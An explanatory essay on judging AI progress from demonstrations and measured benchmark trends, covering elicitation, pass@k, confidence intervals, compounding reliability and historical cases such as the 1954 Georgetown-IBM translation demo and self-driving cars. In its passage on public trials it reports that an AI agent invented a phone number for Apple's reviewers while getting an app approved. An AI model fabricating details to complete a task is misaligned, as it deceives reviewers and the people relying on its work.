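# Demonstrations and measured trends as evidence of AI progress

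## Demonstrations, measurements and the capability curve

Evidence about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving consists mostly of demonstrations and measured trends. A demonstration is a reported instance of a system doing, or failing to do, a particular task, usually once and on a task someone chose. A measured trend is a series of scores, on one scale, from systems of different dates. For a 2026 demonstration described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues told an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. With some human help, the agent got the app into the App Store. An example of a measured trend is a 2026 chart by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the field, which puts more than 200 AI systems from February 2023 to August 2026 on a single scale. The top score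 rises from 126 in March 2023 to 162 in June 2026.

The app shows that the task is possible, but one attempt isn't enough to establish how often the agent would succeed, with which other apps, at what cost, or whether a system from a year earlier would have managed too. The chart is useful for questions like the last one, because it shows how fast scores are changing across many tests. Claude Opus 4.6, the model inside the agent, scores 155 on Epoch's scale, but no one could have predicted from that score that it would get through Apple's forms.

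### Models, agents and the curve

Claude Opus 4.6 is a *model*, a neural network that Anthropic trained to take in text and images and return text. A model alone cannot click a button or keep notes from last week. For that it needs a *harness* (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The app trial used an off-the-shelf harness called OpenClaw. An *agent* is a model in a harness that takes actions and receives the result of each one. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given date. The date matters because thirteen models in succession took the top place on Epoch's scale between September 2024 and June 2026.

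*Elicitation* covers whatever a tester does to get a model's best performance, including the choice of prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. Differences in elicitation are one reason scores are hard to compare. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put its GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. But Astra ran at the "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. These differences don't make the comparison wrong, but they mean the 5.5-point gap reflects the test conditions as well as the models.

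Agents' Last Exam is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models. Once the best models score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. This is called saturation. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models can be compared even over periods in which individual benchmarks saturate.

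The *capability curve* is the level of performance that the best available systems reach, plotted against time. People disagree about which systems should count as available. Epoch's chart includes only released models, but developers also have stronger unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi concedes that with public models alone one can argue for a steady rate of progress, apart from a step at Anthropic's Mythos model. He argues that the curve bends upward when internal models are included.

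*Extrapolation* extends a pattern in past observations to a date or level that nobody has observed yet. Epoch fitted a straight line to the thirteen record-holders and extended it to 1 January 2027, where it reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176 for the next model on the frontier. The line rises 14 points a year, so the ten-point interval equals eight to nine months of progress. That is fairly precise for this kind of forecast, but the forecast is only of a score.

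### What a forecast may be about

People who disagree about "what AI will be able to do" are often talking about different quantities. The most generous is the best result an agent can achieve with a good harness, a large budget and a person on hand to clear incidental obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues aimed for this because they want early warning, and what is possible today under favourable conditions may soon be common. If an agent stalls on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots), a person may solve it, since the trial is not about CAPTCHAs.

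Benchmarks usually report average performance. On MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, another research organisation that tests AI agents, models rebuild real programs from scratch and may work for weeks at a time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best model's score in July at 56%. How useful an average is depends on what it combines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall on the Epoch index, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks this down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. For someone who employs programmers, the software engineering score is the relevant one.

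Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks, and an average score can hide it. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to an OpenAI figure reported by IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard for the model, its chance *p* of a right answer on one attempt would satisfy *p*⁵ = 0.625, so its average accuracy would be about 91%. If it always got the same 62.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong, its average would be 62.5%. The all-five figure fits any average between those two. At the high end, the model could make a mistake on any question, while at the low end it would fail only on certain questions, which its user could learn to expect. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents have improved much more slowly on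 measures of reliability than on average accuracy.

Use in the economy is a further step away, because it depends on prices, law, habit and trust as well as on the model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three stages in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose, and the authors checked it.) A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Products and workflows then adopt it, and later its effects appear in productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between stages vary widely. American manufacturing began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity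 rose across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, shows how much a forecast can depend on the milestone chosen. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap is presumably the time needed for deployment. But Sarma and colleagues also list it among the survey's framing effects, meaning that answers depend on how a question is worded, so the gap is not an estimate of how long adoption takes.

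Models with high scores can still fall short at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

### A point and a slope

A single dated result gives one point on the capability curve. Estimating the slope, which is the change in capability divided by the change in time, takes at least two comparable results. They must use the same tasks and scoring, and any differences in elicitation must be accounted for.

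Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2 in November 2026 included both a demonstration and a measured comparison. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer gave the model an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop and has disk drivers, windows and a login screen. The result is remarkable, but to measure progress with this task, someone would have to give an earlier model the same empty folder, eight days and budget. Anthropic's launch did include a comparison between models on RoboDojo, a benchmark in which models control a simulated two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, but two results are not enough to tell whether a jump of this size is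 normal or a one-off.

Even a long series of measurements can support different forecasts, depending on which trend is extended. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch's top score rose 36 points, or about 11 a year. Epoch draws two trend lines through the data. The line for ordinary models, which runs up to February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, starts in September 2024 and rises 14 points a year. Using the same data, a forecast of 11 points a year and a forecast of 14 will differ by about three points after one year and fifteen after five.

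Measuring a trend also requires a test hard enough that models can still improve their scores. METR's best-known series tracks the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts extending METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can handle in real research work.

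### From staged video to repeated test

Demonstrations vary in how much an outsider can check. Staged videos and displays are the hardest to check, because the maker controls everything the viewer sees and doesn't disclose how many attempts were made or who helped. Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents, drew public attention in January 2026. Security researchers then found exposed databases and, as Sarma and colleagues recount, activity that people had largely directed.

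A video can be honest and still be weak evidence. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's launch text for Fable 5.2, which includes footage of real robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture under the model's control. The footage gives no success rate. The RoboDojo benchmark result directly after it does, but that benchmark doesn't use real robots.

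A real but selected success is better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes giving the same model a single prompt to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. The model wrote six games and got them working on the first try, with no public instructions to follow as far as he could tell. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the success is selected because one person picked the tasks. He also told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year, a goal that nobody could check on launch day. Anthropic's operating system is a success of this grade too, except that Anthropic, which sells the model, reported the result itself.

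Counting the attempts is an easy way to improve a demonstration. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for approved users in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research, accurately modelled 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted. Capsids are protein shells that can carry a gene therapy. The figure still comes from the developer, but readers can compare it with another model's count.

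In a public trial with logs, the organisers fix the criterion for success beforehand, record each human intervention and publish what the agent did, so that others can look for what they missed. The iPhone app trial was of this kind. A later round of review found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which the app's approval alone would not have revealed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), that no reading of them is complete, and that a handful of runs cannot rank one agent above another.

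Repeating a test gives a rate, and running the test on successive models shows how that rate changes. Repeated tests are less realistic, however, because a task needs a precise specification and an automatic check before anyone can run it hundreds of times. Developers can then train their models on tasks of the same form. The grades therefore rank demonstrations by how much an outsider can check, not by how much they matter. They also apply to failures. A screenshot of a chatbot's silly answer is a selected failure and, like the keyboard games, doesn't show the total number of attempts.

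### Who plans by forecasts

Governments need to know which kind of evidence should prompt which plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for revising assumptions, and two of their examples require different kinds of evidence. A few well-documented trials could establish that AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, but establishing that they substantially automate more than half of AI research takes measurement across a whole field. Sarma and colleagues would also have safety measures follow the first appearance of a capability, since a dangerous one can do harm before it is in wide use, while labour policy can wait for observed effects.

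How reliable an agent must be depends on the business using it. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers can use an agent that sometimes fails. A company that wants an agent to handle its accounts needs one that works almost every time, at a known price.

Safety researchers often need to know how fast capabilities are improving. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and a demonstration such as a working operating system can't show whether the company has crossed it. METR has investigated how much Anthropic's own AI systems are speeding up its research. By thezvi's account, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind the conclusions.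 Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

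## What one success or one failure can show

Anthropic presented its model's prototype operating system as a single success and gave no count of attempts. If there was only one attempt, a confidence interval can estimate how often the model would succeed if it started again from the same empty folder. The interval is a range of success rates that fit the observed result. For one success in one trial, the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. It excludes rates below 2.5% because a system with such a rate would have produced this success less than one time in forty. For one failure in one trial, the interval runs from 0% to 97.5%.

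The exact method, which puts the lower end at 2.5%, is cautious. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer two alternatives for small tests: the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that assumes at the start that every success rate is equally likely. For one success in one trial, their formulas give a Wilson interval that starts at 21% and a Bayesian interval from 16% to 99%. All three methods are respectable, but their lower ends differ so widely that the result depends more on the choice of method than on the data.

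The error bars that most evaluators report would be worse than any of these. They rest on the central limit theorem (the CLT of the title) and estimate uncertainty from the spread of the results. A single success or an unbroken run of successes has no spread, so the interval has zero width and implies a success rate of exactly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that even with 100 questions, these supposedly 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

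The first few extra trials narrow the estimate of a success rate the most. Ten successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100%. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 28 of 34 capsids, which gives an interval of about 65% to 93% if those 34 are a fair sample of the capsids users would want to model.

### The best of many attempts

A system that succeeds 5% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of failing 50 times in a row, so someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success to show. A video of that success will look just like one from a system that never fails. Based on one success alone, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 2.5%–100%. If the maker also reports 49 failures, the interval becomes about 0.05%–10.6%.

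Tests of programming ability often make this selection explicit by reporting *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes the tests. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model whose programs pass 50 times out of 200. Its pass@1 is about 25% and its pass@10 about 94%. The probability that all ten attempts pass is about one in a million, so the same model can look very strong or very weak depending on which figure its developer reports.

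Estimating pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to measure the single-attempt rate and put it into the formula, but Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that this gives answers that are consistently too low. They instead generate *n* programs, count the *c* that pass, and calculate what share of all possible sets of *k* programs contains at least one that passes:

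pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one correct program among ten and *k* = 5, the obvious method gives 41% and the paper's method gives 50%. The second figure is correct because a random five out of ten include any given program half the time.

A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who has automatic tests to find the program that works. Without such tests, somebody has to read all *k* answers and recognise the correct one, which may take longer than writing the program.

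Choosing the task is a second kind of selection, and repeating the attempt won't reveal it. Imagine a model that can do five of 100 projects perfectly and the rest not at all. A demonstrator who tries all 100 will find the five and can then repeat them for an audience without failing. The success rate on those five is 100%, but the audience learns nothing about the other 95. The public then selects again by sharing what surprises them, including failures. If a chatbot gives a silly answer to one question in 10,000, it will produce about 100 silly answers per million questions, which people can screenshot and share.

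### Long tasks

If a task has ten steps, the system gets each one right 90% of the time and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The same arithmetic for other cases gives:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each extra nine of reliability per step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets a system handle tasks about ten times as long at roughly the same success rate. This is why developers of self-driving cars talk about a "march of nines".

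A clip of one step going well is therefore weak evidence about the whole job, but success at the whole job is much stronger evidence about each step. If an agent finishes a 100-step task at its only attempt, the lower limit of 2.5% for the whole task corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step. A long success requires many steps in a row to go well, which is a good reason to be more impressed by an operating system than by a clever paragraph.

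Agents can often recover from errors. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and fix it, though it can't repair errors it doesn't notice. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and any error is fatal, it has a 35% chance of finishing ten steps. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 95% and its chance of finishing rises to 60%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten, its chance of finishing rises to 90%.

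Compounding can also make steady progress look sudden. When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, the chance of finishing a 100-step task goes from about 1 in 38,000 to better than 1 in 3. Someone who watched only whole attempts would see only failures until the first success, even while the rate per step was improving.

### Two models or ten

An estimate of the rate of progress from only two models can be very imprecise. Suppose a test measures the length of task each model can complete, with a standard error of half a doubling. A model measured at 60 minutes could then easily be at 42 or 85. If a second model released six months later measures one doubling higher, the estimated rate is two doublings a year. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 doublings, and dividing by half a year gives a standard error of 1.41 doublings a year for the rate. The 95% interval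 is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or about −0.8 to 4.8 doublings a year, so the measurements are compatible with anything from a decline to a doubling every two and a half months.

With ten models spread evenly over three years, and the same error and average rate, the interval becomes 2 ± 0.3 doublings per year, or a doubling time of roughly five to seven months. Most of the gain comes from the longer period, since two models three years apart would already give 2 ± 0.5.

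This calculation treats the errors as independent, which is doubtful when all the models take the same tasks. If the tasks overstate every model's ability by the same amount, the slope doesn't change, and ± 0.3 is too wide. The interval is too narrow if models released close together share errors that models released further apart don't. For example, if the errors of consecutive models have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further model, ± 0.3 becomes about ± 0.45. Errors that grow with task difficulty are worse, because adding more models doesn't remove them. If the test overstates the length of its hardest tasks, the newest models score too high and the slope is too steep.

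No interval of this kind allows for the trend stopping. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory, gives an example in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. For $400 or less, an iPod buyer got 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Had that trend continued, the figure would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone had 256. Once a device could hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos, there was little reason to add more.

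### The first-step fallacy

In early machine translation research, too, the number of problems solved was a poor guide to the work left. Researchers in the 1950s solved many problems quickly, and many thought a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the field's first conference in 1952, visited almost all the major American groups in 1958 and was not convinced. His *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) points out that the many problems already solved were simple, while the "few" that remained were very hard.

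Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it against AI research in general. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as treating every small improvement in a program as a step along "a continuum at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

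I find no way around this objection for anyone who infers the remaining distance from one success.

The analogy of climbing a tree to reach the moon also applies to measured trends, since a monkey that climbs a taller tree every year would show steady progress on a chart. But the analogy works because everyone knows that no tree reaches the moon, and nobody has comparable knowledge of which methods lead to general intelligence. Papert (1968) makes a related reply in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, arguing that being unable to imagine an algorithm is no reason to think that none exists.

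Papert's reply also applies to Bar-Hillel's argument. In an appendix to his survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, he discusses the sentence "The box was in the pen," written about a boy who has found his toy box. A reader knows that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and so takes "pen" to mean a playpen. In a passage that Asia Times (2020) quotes, Bar-Hillel says that "no existing or imaginable program" could do this. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge, he answered that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

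The weaker claim, that early successes didn't put high-quality automatic translation within reach, held up well. Macklovitch largely agreed with Bar-Hillel in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996), a paper from a 1995 symposium. The stronger claim, about every imaginable program, is much easier to refute, because one program that reliably resolves such sentences would be enough. A chatbot's correct answer about this pen wouldn't settle the matter, since the sentence has been in print since 1960 and is probably in the training data. A fair test needs new sentences of the same kind.

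### Performance and competence

People who watch a demonstration rarely confine their conclusions to the task they saw. Brooks explains why in the same essay, first published on his blog as *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also tell us how to pay on the bus. That assumption is reasonable for people, because those abilities usually go together. Brooks calls what we observed performance and what we infer from it competence, and argues that the inference fails for machines. An image labeller of 2017 could produce "people playing Frisbee in a park" but couldn't say whether a person can eat a Frisbee, because it couldn't answer questions at all.

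That example is dated, because anyone can now show the photograph to Claude Opus 4.6 and ask about it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still counts performance versus competence among the four of Brooks's seven "sins" most relevant to the current excitement about AI.

The forum post *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* partly defends generalising from narrow successes. Once researchers had solved chess, they could fairly easily apply the same techniques to other problems that a program can solve by searching a tree of possible moves. This suggests that we should expect a success to carry over to tasks that the same method can solve, whether or not a person would find them similar. That is a better rule than the one we use for people, but it is hard to apply to language models because the class of tasks is very wide and nobody knows exactly where it ends.

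Current models show some of the clustering of abilities that people expect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored high in both mathematics and software engineering. But even models with high scores did not pass Epoch's trial on real work. A strong result in one field is therefore a reason to expect decent results in others, but not a good reason to hand a job over to a model.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people guessed where else a model would succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. The guesses followed consistent patterns that the models' performance didn't match. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

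A more accurate model can produce worse results if its user trusts it too much. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its user can tell which 60, so she uses it only for those. Model B answers 80 correctly and does so well on hard questions that she trusts it with all 100. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses five, A earns 60 points and B loses 20. GPT-4 is an old model, and the size of the effect may well have changed, but higher accuracy alone doesn't remove it.

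Changing a task slightly is an easy way to test whether a performance reflects competence. Brooks notes that people can handle a small change in the rules of a game, but Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, could not. A demonstrator who lets the audience alter the task gives much better evidence of competence than one who repeats it.

A demonstration also may not show whether a system saves time overall. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stage translations of whole scientific articles, and warned that newspaper readers would be "badly deceived". He roughly calculated that a machine would save a translator two hours on a single page. But if 100 scientists each needed twelve minutes to read the clumsy result, instead of six for a good translation, they would lose ten hours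 in total.

### Possible and impossible

These doubts matter little when the claim is that AI can't do something, because one genuine success refutes it. The App Store trial showed that an agent could get an app through Apple's review with some human help, and it would have shown this even after 1,000 failed attempts. Whether a success is genuine still needs checking, because a person may have done the hard part, the solution may have been in the training data, or the check may have been loose enough for a lucky guess to pass.

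A failure, unlike a success, doesn't settle whether AI can do a task. The claim that AI can't do it covers every model, prompt, tool and budget, and a failed attempt tests only one combination of them. Even 50 failures in a row are evidence only about that combination, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate still reaches 7%. The model might have succeeded on the first try with a better harness. Sceptics who post a chatbot's mistake have therefore shown less than they think if their claim is about what the technology can do.

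When the claim is about reliability, by contrast, one failure refutes "it never gets this wrong", and no single success can establish it. Bar-Hillel relied on this in 1960 when he offered to produce Russian sentences, invented or taken from print, that any proposed program would mistranslate. It was fair for him to pick the failures because his opponents were promising fully automatic, high-quality translation. But those sentences couldn't be used to estimate how often a program would fail on an ordinary page.

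Brooks quotes Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He adds that he should probably be wary of making that mistake himself.

### When one result should change a forecast

How much a result should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how much more likely the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that current agents can do a certain kind of task, meaning that they would succeed 80% of the time. If they can't, they would still succeed 1% of the time by luck. An independent group announces the task in advance, makes one attempt and reports a success. That success is 80 times more likely if the agents are capable, so by Bayes' rule her estimate should rise from 5% to 81%.

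Now suppose that a company made 50 attempts and published the one that worked. Incapable agents would succeed at least once in 50 attempts with probability 39%, so a published success is only about two and a half times as likely if the agents are capable. Her estimate rises from 5% to 12%. The demonstration may be identical in both cases, and her estimates differ only because of what she knows about how it was selected.

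Her initial confidence matters too. If she had been 95% sure that the agents were capable, even success on the single announced attempt would raise her confidence only to 99.9%. Forecasters should change their forecasts a lot when they thought a result very unlikely and know how it was selected.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. A forecaster who starts at 50% should lower her estimate to 17% after one failure in a well-run trial. But if there is an even chance that a bad prompt or a missing tool would have stopped any agent, she should lower it only to 38%.

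A forecaster can't tell from one surprising success how much to revise her later predictions. If she expected a capability in 2032 and it arrives in 2026, she underestimated either the level AI had already reached or how fast it was improving, and the one success doesn't show which. If she got only the level wrong, she should bring later milestones forward by six years too. If she got the speed wrong, she should bring the more distant ones forward by more than that.

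## Past demonstrations and what followed them

Older demonstrations are easier to learn from than new ones because we know what followed them. Three of the four cases below began with an apparent success and one with a failure. In each case, people drew conclusions about the future that we can now compare with what happened.

### Russian into English, 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a keyboard, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Plumb (1954) reported the event on the front page of the New York Times in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*. He wrote that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words, but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number it could store. The scholars behind the system believed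 that within a few years it might make translation quick, accurate and easy, especially in technical subjects.

Léon Dostert, who led the work at IBM's partner, Georgetown University, told another newspaper that machine translation in important areas of several languages might well be a fact "five, perhaps three, years hence" (quoted in Hutchins (2004), *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

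The program had a dictionary and six rules. Each dictionary entry was a Russian word, stem or ending, with at most two English equivalents and some code numbers. A code on one entry triggered a rule, which used the codes on a neighbouring entry to determine which equivalent to print and whether to swap the word order. For example, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "angle" before the ending *-a* and as "coal" before *-ya*. Another rule translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun.

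The program did translate by rule, but Paul Garvin, the project's linguist, had chosen sentences that suited the rules. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Nearly every verb was in the third person, and the dictionary stored verbs such as "is determined" whole, in the only form the sentences needed. About two thirds of the 60-odd sentences were on organic chemistry and varied a few patterns (making alcohol from potatoes, making starch from potatoes). With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences like these. The other twenty or so were on subjects such as law and military affairs, and the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. Journalists preferred this second group, so the public read about the part of the system that generalised least.

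Hutchins doesn't call the 1954 demonstration a fraud. The program did produce the output, and Dostert wanted a showcase that would attract money. It eventually did, with a grant in June 1956 that apparently came because Soviet researchers had taken up the subject too. Georgetown put more than twenty researchers on the problem. They studied the coding of the 1954 program for a few months and dropped it. By January 1957, the earlier of Dostert's two dates, four groups at Georgetown were trying four other methods.

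In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to evaluate machine translation research for the agencies funding it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) records that when Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more. In a separate test, readers of physics papers were 21% slower with raw machine output than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. With machine output corrected by editors, comprehension was still 13% lower. ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

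The committee also printed some of the 1954 sentences next to the output of four newer systems. The old sentences were easier to read. One of the newer systems printed both meanings of an ambiguous Russian word, listing "onion/bow" among the plants in a biology experiment. ALPAC called the early samples "deceptively encouraging", but Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid, since the 1954 team had fitted its program to a few dozen sentences and the later systems had to translate an article they hadn't been fitted to. He is right. Anyone who used the 1954 samples as a baseline would have concluded that the field had gone backwards for ten years. In translation and in other fields, a polished demonstration distorts measurements of later progress as well as forecasts.

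Success with a small vocabulary was poor evidence of success with a large one. One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though it isn't clear that Dostert said so. Storing more words was easy compared with choosing among their meanings. Each new word can have more than two meanings, and in real sentences the clue to the right one can be further away than the next word. John Pierce, ALPAC's chairman, wrote afterwards that "small-scale experiments and work with miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive". He wanted $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational research on language, at a scale where the real problems would show up.

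ALPAC's own outlook has held up well. It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but didn't rule one out, and it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but thought it "anybody's guess" how soon. By the time Nelson (1967) reported on the committee's findings in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Google opened its free translation service to the public in 2006. This was the kind of technology Dostert had predicted, but it came about half a century later than he expected.

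### Self-driving cars

In July 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that mostly steered itself. They called the trip "No Hands Across America". According to Jochem's account, published in Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*, the minivan steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The equipment and software had cost less than $20,000. A camera below the mirror picked out lane markings, oil spots and ruts, and a program called RALPH turned the wheel. RALPH only steered, and the researchers handled the throttle and brake, according to *Navlab 5*, by Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute.

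In Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015), Pomerleau recalled predicting at the time of the demonstration that full autonomy was 10 to 20 years off, though he may have remembered his forecast as better than it was. In the same article, he thought commercial self-driving vehicles were still five or ten years away. Earlier in 2015, a car equipped by the parts supplier Delphi had done 99% of its own driving between San Francisco and New York, less than one percentage point more than the car in the demonstration twenty years before.

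The headline percentage was a poor measure in both years. Delphi's car did its own driving while the minivan only steered, so progress was larger than the difference between the percentages. But neither percentage measures what would have happened on the remaining miles without a person to take the wheel. In 1995 those miles included fresh asphalt without lane markings, low sun and shadows, all of which a driverless car must handle.

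Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described an early self-driving car ride in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had arranged the ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Karpathy recalled that the car made no mistakes and that he came away thinking self-driving was very close.

He attributes the delay to the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. At Tesla he saw two or three nines in five years. He now says that demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed", especially those prepared for show, though he minds them a bit less if he can interact with the system himself.

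The march of nines describes steady exponential progress, although it is often quoted as a reason for pessimism. If each nine takes equal work, and the work continues at an even pace, the failure rate falls tenfold at regular intervals. At two or three nines in five years, each nine takes 20 to 30 months. A car at 90% in 2014 would then reach 99.999% between late 2020 and 2024, which is roughly when driverless taxis became a real service. The close fit is suspicious, since Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines Tesla had gone through and didn't say whether the percentages apply to miles, rides or something else. Still, his account explains why one perfect ride told him so little, because a car that fails on one ride in ten gives nine passengers out of ten a perfect ride.

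Showing that a car is safer than a person takes far more driving than any demonstration can include. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. Crashes that cause serious injury are rarer. By Waymo's current figures, human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 of them per million miles, or one in nearly five million. If such crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a fleet only as safe as human drivers would avoid them for *m* million miles is e^(−0.21*m*), which falls to 5% at about 14 million miles. The 1995 trip covered a five-thousandth of that distance, so even if the car had driven the whole way without human help or a crash, the trip could not have shown whether it was safer than a person.

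Waymo's fleet did eventually drive those 14 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used 7.14 million rider-only miles driven through the end of October 2023. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million. In an earlier update, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 14 million in under a month.

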